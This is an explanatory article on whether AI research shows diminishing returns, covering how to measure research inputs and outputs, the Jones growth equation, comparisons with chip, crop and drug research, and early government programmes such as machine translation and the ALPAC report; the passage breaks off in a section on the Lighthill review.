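# Progress in artificial intelligence since the 1950s measured against investment

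## What "diminishing returns" means for AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, recognising speech, translating or writing programs. Research under that name began in the mid-1950s with small groups at a few universities, and by the 2020s it had become an industry. The results have improved enormously, and the resources behind them have also grown enormously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power developers use to train a model (to fit the program to its data) has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Ten years of growth at that rate multiplies computing power by between one million and ten million. Staff numbers at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year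 from 2023 to 2025.

Impressive results are weak evidence that returns have held up, because inputs have grown so much. A field that multiplies its computing power a millionfold should make some progress even if each extra operation contributes far less than the one before. Whether returns have held up depends on which inputs and outputs one counts and which relation between them one means, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether returns are diminishing.

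### What goes in

People who study AI's progress count its inputs in money, in researchers or in computing power (compute, for short).

Spending is an attractive measure of research because it covers everything a laboratory buys, but it has to be adjusted for prices. If a budget doubles while wages double, the laboratory can buy no more research than before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a study of research in many industries, therefore divides spending by the earnings of college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This correction suits AI less well because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not, and no ready-made price index fits the mixture. Large budgets can also push up the prices laboratories pay, a problem that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) raise in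 *Estimating Idea Production*, their survey of ways to measure returns to research.

Measuring investment by the number of researchers avoids the need for prices, but it requires a decision about whom to count. For chess programs, the count could include only the handful of people working on the strongest program, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts near zero, which makes the same technical progress look like a poorer return. A headcount also leaves out computers, so if researchers make faster progress partly because extra computers let them run more experiments, the computers' contribution is attributed to the researchers.

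Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. Most reports give training compute, which counts the operations used to train the finished model but not the experiments that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. If that share had stayed constant over time, training compute would still be a fair guide to the trend in total research compute, but outsiders have too little data to check.

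Whatever unit a study uses, it has to measure the research that produced the output, which is sometimes impossible. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light among their cases, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes had all contributed, and they could not assemble a data series for all the relevant research.

### What comes out

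Outputs are more varied, and each common measure has a characteristic blind spot.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed task | The share of test questions a system gets right | Progress beyond the top of the scale, since a system at 99 per cent has almost no room left |
| Rating | Strength relative to opponents, such as the Elo rating in chess | What a point is worth in any unit outside the game |
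| Error rate | The share of cases a system gets wrong | Which errors remain, and whether they are the ones that matter |
| Composite index | One number per model, combined from many tests | A natural unit, so that "twice as capable" has no obvious meaning |
| Efficiency at fixed performance | The compute needed to match an earlier system | Whatever newer systems do that the earlier one could not do at all |
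| Economic value | Revenue, or the benefit to users | Benefits nobody pays for, and uses that have yet to spread |

Whether progress seems to be slowing can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a speech recogniser improves from 90 per cent accuracy to 95 and then to 97.5, its accuracy gains shrink from 5 points to 2.5, but its error rate halves both times. Chess ratings raise the same problem, but they can be converted into equivalent gains in computing speed. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues use a published conversion in which a gain of about 99 rating points is equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. A steady rise in rating therefore represents exponential growth in efficiency.

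Measuring efficiency at fixed performance has the advantage that a doubling always means the same thing. The usual measure in AI is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better methods had reduced the training compute needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. A single number is still a simplification, because an improvement may save a lot of compute on a large model and hardly any on a small one. The measured rate of progress then depends on the size of the model.

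### Average and marginal returns

If a laboratory's 100 researchers improve its algorithms by 10 per cent a year, and 200 would improve them by 14 per cent, doubling the team lowers the average return, which is output divided by all the input, from 0.1 to 0.07 percentage points per researcher. The marginal return is the output added by the additional input. The second hundred researchers add 4 points, or 0.04 each. The average return is useful for judging whether the whole programme was worth its cost, but a decision about hiring the second hundred depends on the marginal return. This is much harder to estimate from history, because each year has only one level of effort and there is no record of what a larger team would have done.

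Much of the evidence on returns to research consists of averages. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their use of wages partly corrects for the difference between the average researcher and the marginal one, since less able recruits tend to earn less and so count for less. Erdil and colleagues doubt that this correction is enough.

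Elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. It equals the marginal return divided by the average return. In the imaginary laboratory it is about 0.5, and any value below 1 means that further hiring lowers the average return.

### An equation for research

The standard formula for returns to research comes from the economics of growth. In many models of the early 1990s, a country with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction and proposed a modified model. Economists have since applied its central equation to particular technologies, among them computer hardware, crops and medicine:

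(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The symbols stand for the following:

- A is the level of the technology. Jones had the productivity of a whole economy in mind; for AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. Dividing it by A turns it into a proportional growth rate, such as 10 per cent a year.
- I is the research effort going in at that moment, in whatever unit one has chosen.
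- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace: the growth rate when A and I both equal 1.
- β (beta) measures how strongly past progress slows further progress.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to current effort.

"Diminishing returns" can refer to three different features of this equation, and a technology can show one of them without showing all three.

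Rising difficulty means β is above 0. The same effort then yields a smaller percentage gain as the technology advances, as would happen if researchers found the easy improvements first. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed team can sustain is multiplied by 2^(−β). It halves if β is 1 and drops by 13 per cent if β is 0.2. If β is 0, a fixed team could deliver the same percentage gain every year, and if it is negative, earlier discoveries would make later ones easier.

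Crowding means that λ is below 1, so doubling the effort at a given moment less than doubles the pace of progress. This can happen because two teams find the same thing, or because some work has to wait for other work to finish. With λ at 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues use to check their results, doubling the effort speeds up progress by 68 per cent. They expect crowding to be worse when effort doubles within a year than when it builds up slowly, and they find no consensus on the right value of λ. Some economists have considered a λ above 1, on the grounds that researchers benefit from one another's company.

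Lagging growth means that the technology grows more slowly than the effort behind it over the long run. The condition follows from the equation in two steps. If A grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is constant, so A^(−β) · I^λ must be constant too. That is possible only if the growth of I, multiplied by λ, exactly offsets the growth of A, multiplied by β. Writing g for a growth rate:

λ · g_I = β · g_A, and therefore g_A / g_I = λ/β = r

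The ratio r is called the returns to research. Research effort that grows by 10 per cent a year sustains annual growth in the technology of 5 per cent if r = 0.5 and 20 per cent if r = 2.

Growth can lag only if difficulty is rising, because r falls below 1 only when β is larger than λ, which is positive. But rising difficulty and crowding can both be present while r stays above 1, as long as β is smaller than λ. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, has default values for software that fit this case, with a β of 0.32 and an r of 1.25, which imply a λ of 0.4. The model's β is uncertain by about a factor of ten, so these values are better treated as an illustration than as a finding. Computer chips are a more extreme case. The research effort needed to keep doubling their density rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, but Bloom and colleagues estimate β for chips at only 0.2, which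 makes r equal to 5 if λ = 1.

### A worked example

The case where β and λ both equal 1 shows how much the meanings can differ. A cancels on both sides of the equation, leaving dA/dt = θ · I, so each unit of effort adds the same absolute amount to A, however advanced the technology already is.

Suppose A starts at 1 and the initial effort adds 0.5 a year. If effort stays constant, A reaches 2 after two years, 4 after six, 8 after fourteen and 16 after thirty. A grows by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Now suppose effort doubles every two years instead.

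| Year | A with constant effort | Growing effort (start = 1) | A with growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 8 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 16 | 22.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 32 | 45.7 |

The technology in the last column grows slightly faster at first, then settles into doubling every two years, as the effort does. Research productivity, the percentage growth per unit of effort, falls by a factor of about 46 over the decade. It is correct to say both that research productivity has collapsed and that the technology's growth is keeping pace with the growth in effort. Difficulty is rising (β = 1), there is no crowding (λ = 1), and growth does not lag (r = 1).

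The steady doubling of A lasts only as long as effort keeps doubling. If effort froze at its year-ten level, the next doubling would take 2.9 years and the one after that 5.7. A smooth exponential record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if budgets stopped growing.

One might object that the "collapse" is an artefact of counting in percentages, since every unit of effort in the example produces the same absolute gain. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark at all. It is a reasonable benchmark for algorithmic efficiency, because a doubling halves the compute needed, whatever the starting point. The case for it is much less clear for a test score or a composite index. For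 such measures, Erdil and colleagues suggest expressing output in a form that one would expect to grow exponentially when effort does, which may mean using the logarithm or exponential of the raw number.

### Estimating r

Because r is a ratio of two growth rates, the quickest way to estimate it is to divide one by the other. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method, and it is exact only once both series are growing exponentially at steady rates. For the ten years in the table, it gives 1.1, while the true value is 1. The error can be larger with real data. For Stockfish, the naive estimate is nearly three times the estimate from a fuller statistical fit.

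Very smooth data pose a different problem, because when technology and effort both rise steadily, every pair of β and λ with the same ratio fits the record about equally well. In the figures that Bloom and colleagues use for the United States, productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the two exponents. A record may therefore show fairly clearly that a technology has lagged behind the effort spent on it, but not how large β and λ each are. If r is 0.5, for example, steeply rising difficulty with no crowding (β = 2, λ = 1) fits such a record about as well as a milder rise with considerable crowding (β = 1, λ = 0.5).

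### When the technology supplies the effort

In every case so far, the effort came from outside, through someone's decision to hire people or buy machines. When effort is set this way, growth changes only gradually as r passes 1. A technology with r = 0.9 grows a little more slowly than the effort behind it, and one with r = 1.1 grows a little faster.

The value r = 1 becomes a dividing line if the technology does the research itself, as some expect of AI. Suppose that effort rises in proportion to A, so that a program twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same computers. Putting A in place of I turns the right-hand side of the equation into θ · A^(λ−β). If λ is smaller than β (r below 1), the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for instance, it halves each time A doubles. If λ equals β, A grows exponentially without any added people or machines.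 If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the growth rate itself rises with A. Taken literally, the formula then has A reaching infinity in finite time, which is a good reason to expect β or λ to change along the way.

The threshold for r is exactly 1 only under that assumption of proportionality. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other elasticities and compare the product with 1. The first elasticity measures how much AI systems' abilities rise as algorithms improve, and the second measures how much research effort rises with those abilities. Erdil and colleagues use a different model, in which research effort grows with an economy's stock of capital. Growth in that model becomes explosive once the sum of r and the elasticity of economic output with respect to capital exceeds 1. If that elasticity were one third, r would only need to exceed two thirds.

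The value of r also depends on the units used to measure A. Replacing A with its square would double every growth rate of the technology, and therefore r, without changing anything in the world. An r of 1 marks the boundary only if A is measured in units where doubling it doubles the amount of research it supplies. Unlike a chess rating or an exam score, algorithmic efficiency may come close to meeting this condition, at least where the same computers can run more copies of a program.

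## The field as a whole, beside other fields of research

In most fields that economists have measured, sustaining a steady percentage rate of progress has taken more and more research. Bloom and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the American economy. In most cases they measured research effort as an "effective number of researchers", meaning research spending divided by graduate earnings.

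### Chips, crops and medicine

Chips are the best-known case and the closest to AI, which runs on them. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35 per cent a year. They measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Because this effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity halved about every ten years.

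The size of the increase depends on whose spending is counted. If each company's budget counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, the increase is 8-fold. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the growth of a young company that did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

| Field and measure of output | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
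|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: growth in transistor count | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn: growth in yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn: the same, with research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton: the same, with research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Medicine: new drugs approved in the United States | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
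| Heart disease: years of life saved, effort counted in clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| American economy: growth in productivity | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Cotton is the only exception in the table to the fall in research productivity, and its productivity also fell if only seed research counts as effort. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the American companies in the sample.

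Research productivity can fall steeply even where the returns to research, r, are high. It fell by 6.8 per cent a year in chips and 5.1 per cent in the American economy, yet r is about 5 for chips and only about a quarter for the economy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the fall in chips was so steep because the industry expanded its research so much. AI's inputs have grown faster still. If research effort grows by 50 per cent a year and the technology improves at a steady percentage rate, research productivity halves in under two years, whatever that rate is. For AI, r is therefore more informative than the fall in research productivity.

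### Constant effort and constant gains

Much of the dispute over these results concerns the choice to measure progress in percentages. Clancy (2023), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find? A Short Review of the Evidence*, an essay in an OECD volume on AI in science, gives the example of corn in the United States. From 1980 to 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Because yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, the same annual gain fell from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent. Bloom and colleagues would call this falling research productivity, while their critics would call it a constant return.

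Clancy adds that the actual calculation is less simple. This matters for corn because the effort he treats as constant is agricultural research in general, while research on corn rose at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009, by the estimates in the table. If those estimates are right, it took several times the effort to keep adding about the same number of bushels, so the return on research fell in bushels as well as in percentages.

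For chips, the result reverses if growth is measured in transistors rather than percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate that the number of transistors on a chip was growing more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the transistors gained per researcher rose 64,000-fold. Percentages still seem the better unit for chips, as for algorithmic efficiency, because a doubling is worth roughly the same whatever the starting point.

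Guzey and colleagues also object that the unit changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips and crops in percentages but medical progress in years of life, because life expectancy has historically risen in a straight line. If the unit is always chosen so that past progress looks steady, output is constant by construction, and measured research productivity depends only on the number of researchers. This is a good argument against saying that "ideas" have become harder to find, since nobody has counted ideas. It is a much weaker argument against the narrower claim that maintaining the historical pace of progress has taken growing effort. Bloom and colleagues defend roughly that claim in a reply that Guzey and colleagues print with their essay. They accept that ideas have no natural unit, and add that where exponentially growing effort has produced only linear gains,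 exponential growth must be even harder to achieve.

### Disputed inputs

The effort series is open to challenge too. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise in chip research into a fall by half:

- Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already calculated.
- Semiconductors have found other uses, such as solar cells and sensors. If half of the remaining research served those uses, the rise is 4-fold.
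- If the best engineers left for software, so that the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, output per head might have dropped by a factor of four. That would cancel the rise altogether.
- If ageing, bureaucratic companies made it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, the effective input would have halved.

Only the first adjustment rests on data about the chip industry's research. A company that gets less from the same researchers has lower research productivity, whatever the reason, so the fourth is not really a correction to the input. Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the required effort stayed constant, and use the exercise to show how fragile the number is.

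Their point about talent does expose a weakness in the method, which uses wages to measure differences in ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, counted as 1.2 researchers by that measure, because he earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard and the average man with a four-year degree earned about $20,500.

Bloom and colleagues measure the research output of the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. This is a poor measure of what researchers achieved over a decade, because recessions and badly allocated capital can lower it without any loss of technology. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

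Erdil and colleagues re-analysed the same American data and raised a more basic doubt. Research effort and productivity are so closely correlated that the 67 yearly figures are worth only about three for separating the effects of rising difficulty from those of crowding. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that multiplies the number of observations by one minus the squared correlation, a factor of about 0.05 here. The ratio r is easier to estimate. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of 0.27. A fuller statistical fit gives 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06.

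This second estimate assumes that research effort speeds up productivity growth (λ > 0), which the data support only weakly. When Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 artificial variants of the data, λ came out negative in six of them, and a standard test could not rule out zero (p = 0.13). There are good reasons to believe that research contributes to productivity, but the fact that research effort and productivity both rose smoothly adds little evidence.

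After reviewing evidence on chips, crops, drugs, companies and scientific papers, Clancy finds few exceptions to the rule that constant proportional progress takes growing investment. There is no agreed cause. Researchers may simply find the easier improvements first, but Clancy also lists explanations that don't depend on the remaining improvements being harder, such as companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the pressure to collect citations. A field with new institutions and a young workforce might escape some of these, so the record of other fields is only a reasonable starting point for predicting progress in AI.

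### Computing power as an input from another industry

AI differs from corn or cancer research in that one of its main inputs becomes rapidly cheaper through other people's work. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, build this into a model of the field as a whole. They use a production function, the economist's standard formula for how inputs combine into output:

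Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

- Y is the output of AI research. They try several measures, including papers, patents and benchmark scores.
- K is the stock of computing power, in operations per second. They take American private investment in computers, convert each year's spending into computing power at that year's price, and subtract depreciation.
- L is the number of people whom the American census records as computer scientists or systems analysts.
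- A is productivity, which covers everything that the two inputs leave out. For each measure of output, they fit one average value of A to the whole period.

The exponents are elasticities, so one per cent more computing power raises output by 0.2 per cent, and one per cent more people raises it by 0.8 per cent. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the output.

K has doubled about every two years. Douglas and Verstyuk attribute almost all of this growth to falling prices, since investment rose much more modestly. If a laboratory's staff and computer budget stay fixed while the price of computing halves every two years, its computing power grows 32-fold in a decade. Its output scales with computing power raised to the power of 0.2, so output doubles. Returns therefore rise if investment is measured in money, because output per dollar doubles, but diminish sharply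 if it is measured in computing power, because output per unit of computing power falls to a sixteenth.

An AI laboratory's accounts don't include most of the research that made its computers cheaper. At the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, the chip industry's research effort doubles in about ten years. AI developers pay for some of this research when they buy chips, and so do buyers of phones, cars and office computers. AI research can look cheap for what it achieves partly because these other customers have shared the cost of developing the chips it depends on.

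### Why an exponent of 0.2 gives a ten-year doubling

The number of AI papers published each year has doubled about every ten years, as has the number of patents, while computing power has doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk offer a simple explanation for the difference. They propose that each doubling of computing power multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so output doubles after five doublings of computing power, which take about ten years.

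The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out L, the number of researchers, which has the larger exponent. If K doubles every two years, it grows at a continuously compounded rate of 35 per cent a year, which adds 0.2 × 35, or about 7 percentage points, to the growth of output. That alone is enough to double output in ten years. Each 1 per cent of growth in the number of researchers should add another 0.8 points.

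| Growth in researchers, per year | Predicted growth in output, per year | Predicted doubling time | Change in A needed for a ten-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9% | 10 years | none |
| 2.5% | 8.9% | 7.8 years | −2% a year |
| 5% | 10.9% | 6.3 years | −4% a year |
| 10% | 14.9% | 4.6 years | −8% a year |

The census count grew faster than employment in general, although its growth slowed considerably after 2000. If papers and patents still doubled only every ten years, A must have been falling. The fit that Douglas and Verstyuk report shows this mismatch, with papers and patents mostly above the model's predictions in the earlier decades and usually below them in the latest one. For these two outputs, the model therefore suggests a decline in research productivity like the one Bloom and colleagues found elsewhere.

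### Faster progress on benchmarks

Benchmarks lead to the opposite conclusion. Single tests have a top score, so Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from Papers With Code, a public database of results. It covers 8,858 tests, each pairing a task with a dataset, from Atari games to machine translation. When new records appear, the index rises by their average percentage improvement over the old ones, multiplied by the ratio of tests improved to tests added in the past year. Tests that attract more entries count for more in the average.

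The index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, as do several narrower benchmark measures, including one derived from computer chess ratings. A doubling is hard to interpret because the index can grow faster when researchers improve results on more of the existing tests, even if no single improvement is larger than before. Only 1,106 of the 8,858 combinations have ten or more results, so there is little history for many of the tests.

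Taken at face value, a doubling every 2.5 to 3 years is growth of 23 to 28 per cent a year. In the model, computing power contributes 7 points of this. To supply the rest, the number of researchers would have had to grow by 20 to 26 per cent a year. If it grew more slowly, either A rose, meaning research became more productive, or AI used more computing power than the model assumes.

Douglas and Verstyuk give reasons to suspect the last of these. Their K covers all privately owned computers in America, and they assume that AI's share of it stayed constant. As a rough check, they compare the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, with total American investment in computer equipment. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3 per cent of that investment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. If AI's share of computing also grew sixfold over those years, output's predicted annual growth would rise by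 about 3 percentage points, and its doubling time would fall from ten years to seven.

They also cite a much faster trend, in which the computing power used to train individual leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. The computing power of the field as a whole may well have grown more slowly. If it did grow that fast, an exponent of 0.2 would imply that output doubled every 2.5 years. Growth in computing power alone would then account for the benchmark record, without any contribution from additional researchers or better productivity.

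So the same benchmark record is compatible with rising, constant or falling research productivity, depending on how fast AI's computing power grew. AI's share of all computing power also cannot exceed 100 per cent, and once it reaches that limit, computing power for AI can grow no faster than computing power in general.

### How firm the exponent is

Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent of 0.2 from 2017 data on the American industry "scientific research and development services", not from data on AI. About 80 per cent of the industry's value added went to employees, and they assigned the remaining 20 per cent to computing power. In theory, each input's share of income equals its elasticity when laboratories choose their inputs efficiently and markets are competitive. Using an independent source was better than choosing the value that fits best, but this one covers every kind of commercial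 research, including work that depends far more on laboratory benches than on computers.

The results are sensitive to this number. For the American economy as a whole, the share that does not go to employees is about 45 per cent, and with that exponent a two-year doubling of computing power would double output every 4.4 years. In a laboratory that spent as much on computing as on salaries, the exponent would be 0.5 and the doubling time four years. The formula also implies that the split between payroll and computing stays the same however cheap computing becomes, which would poorly describe any laboratory whose computer bills have outgrown its wage bill. The exponent could also be lower than 0.2, which Douglas and Verstyuk regard as an upper bound because the remaining 20 per cent also has to cover costs such as energy.

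Another difficulty is that this equation uses people and computers to explain the level of output, whereas the Jones equation uses research effort to explain how fast a technology improves. Explaining the level makes sense for papers, because a field of constant size may well publish a constant number each year. It makes less sense for benchmarks, because the best score reflects all progress to date. Read literally, the model predicts that if a field's staff and computers stopped growing, it would make no further progress on any test unless A rose.

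### The missing winters

Douglas and Verstyuk date the AI winters, periods of reduced funding, to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. They remark in a footnote that these periods do not stand out as exceptions to their model. If so, the funding cuts did little to change the long-run relation between inputs and output.

Their data could hardly have shown anything else. Before 2000 they have only one observation per decade, so the first AI winter falls between two data points. Cancelling government AI grants would also have barely changed their inputs, which count all privately owned computers and all computer scientists in the country, whether or not they had anything to do with AI. To find out what the cuts did, one has to look at the budgets and results of particular programmes.

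### More authors and longer reference lists

Clancy reports that publications across science grew over the past century mostly because the number of authors grew equally fast. Papers per author hardly changed during the twentieth century. A count of papers may therefore be a better measure of how many people work in a field than of how much each of them discovers.

Charlie Harrison looked for more direct signs of rising difficulty in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He tested the "burden of knowledge", economists' idea that as a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, so they specialise and work in larger teams. Harrison took 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-established AI journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints from 2012 onwards with more than 15 citations each.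 The average numbers of co-authors and references rose over time in both groups, more steeply among the preprints. Other researchers had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

A growing burden of knowledge would produce both trends, but they have other possible causes. A commenter on the post suggested that graduate students now have to publish more and do so by joining one another's papers. Large experiments may also need more people, regardless of how much each person knows. The studies of mathematics and economics examined authors' first publications and their age at the time, which is closer to measuring how long it takes to reach the frontier. Harrison examined neither. In his reply to the commenter, he conceded that he had stated his conclusion too strongly and called the evidence a "weak update" to a view he already held.

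The commenter also expected that AI papers had grown in number faster than AI researchers, which would suggest that publishable ideas were becoming easier to find. Harrison agreed that the ratio of those growth rates was the key quantity for returns to research and asked for the figures, but the commenter could not find the comparison he had in mind.

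## Government programmes, 1956 to 1993

Douglas and Verstyuk have too few early observations to show how the AI winters affected research. Records of individual government programmes are patchy, but several include a budget, goals and an official assessment of what the spending achieved.

### From a summer grant to a billion dollars

The Rockefeller Foundation spent $7,500 on the workshop that launched AI under that name. In 1955 the mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, with Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, proposed a summer of joint work at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American public support for computing, the grant mainly covered the academics' salaries and expenses, while companies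 paid for the researchers they sent. The workshop's total cost was therefore higher than the grant.

The armed forces were already supporting related work. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic. But support was modest. When McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957, they got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in return for supervising some graduate students.

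In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Project MAC, which ARPA funded at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. ARPA attached few conditions. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) quotes Newell's recollection that his group at Carnegie described its plans in general terms and then did what it thought right. This freedom may have helped the research, but it left later reviewers few stated goals to judge the results against.

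| Spending | Period | Dollars at the time | Today's dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop | 1956 | $7,500 | $90,000 |
| AI within Project MAC, per year | mid-1960s | $0.8 million | $8 million |
| American machine translation | 1953–1965 | $19.8 million | $210 million |
| All federal AI research in America | 1988 | $274 million | $750 million |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
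| Japan's Fifth Generation | ten years from the early 1980s | $500 million | $1.4 billion |

The last column multiplies each sum by the rise in American consumer prices since about the middle of the period: nearly 12-fold since 1956, 11-fold since 1960 and 2.7-fold since 1988. This roughly shows what taxpayers gave up, but not what laboratories could buy, because computing has become much cheaper. All these sums are small compared with corporate spending on AI in the 2020s.

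### The verdict on machine translation

Machine translation is the best-documented early case. By 1964 the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded research on it for about a decade, mostly in the hope of reading Russian science cheaply. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The committee chose to judge the work by its practical use.

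An appendix to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts the total cost of American translation research at $19,806,696, of which the armed forces had paid 60 per cent. In *ALPAC*, a critical review from within the translation field, Hutchins (1996) argues that the figure was closer to $12–13 million. The official total includes $1.36 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that was not directly about translation. He also suspects that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went on developing computer equipment. Deducting that part is debatable, since the research needed computers, but even Hutchins's lower figure is large.

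To assess quality, the committee used results from a test in which people read the same Russian documents as human translations, raw machine output and machine output corrected by an editor. The table compares the two machine versions with the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
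| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The unedited machine translations were unpleasant to read. In the committee's samples, one system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" and another turned cells of various tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Editing removed much of the cost advantage. In 1962, after eight years of work, researchers at Georgetown University tried to produce usable translations by editing machine output, but this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

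The committee also found little need for machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Even a good system would have saved only what those translators charged. The committee concluded that no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

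Hutchins accepts that the quality was poor and did not justify the spending, but he objects to some of the committee's comparisons. The committee remarked that a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable sentences than the systems of 1964. But the demonstration program had been built for a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate unprepared text, and two of the four were still prototypes. He also faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian, when companies were trading in many languages. The committee's cost estimates were also less unfavourable to machine translation than its conclusion. Hutchins reports that human translation was cheaper than raw machine output for documents with more than 20 readers, which implies that the machine was cheaper for documents with only a few.

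Large-scale American funding of translation research then stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science* on ALPAC's verdict, found that only a few American institutions had projects. ALPAC did not cause all of the decline, since the Georgetown project had received no money since 1963 and Harvard's had ended in 1964. The committee also wanted research on language to continue. In a supplementary statement, Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which was more than the average of about $2 million a year that the agencies had been spending on translation.

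ALPAC's forecast concerned the near future, so the fact that computers now translate well enough for everyday use does not refute it. ALPAC called a quick success very unlikely but did not rule one out. It also printed a letter in which Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT, predicted that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical.

Later experience counts against the committee's view of how to reach the goal. Its members expected progress to come from better theories of grammar and meaning, but the programs that eventually succeeded learned mainly from very large collections of text. Those programs needed data and computing power that nobody had in 1966, so although the goal was achievable, more money for the existing approach would probably not have brought success much sooner.

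### Lighthill and the first winter

In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He was sceptical of the whole field, especially robotics. According to the National Research Council, he argued that any successes owed more to modelling in established disciplines than to AI itself. The National Research Council also says he had no expertise in AI.

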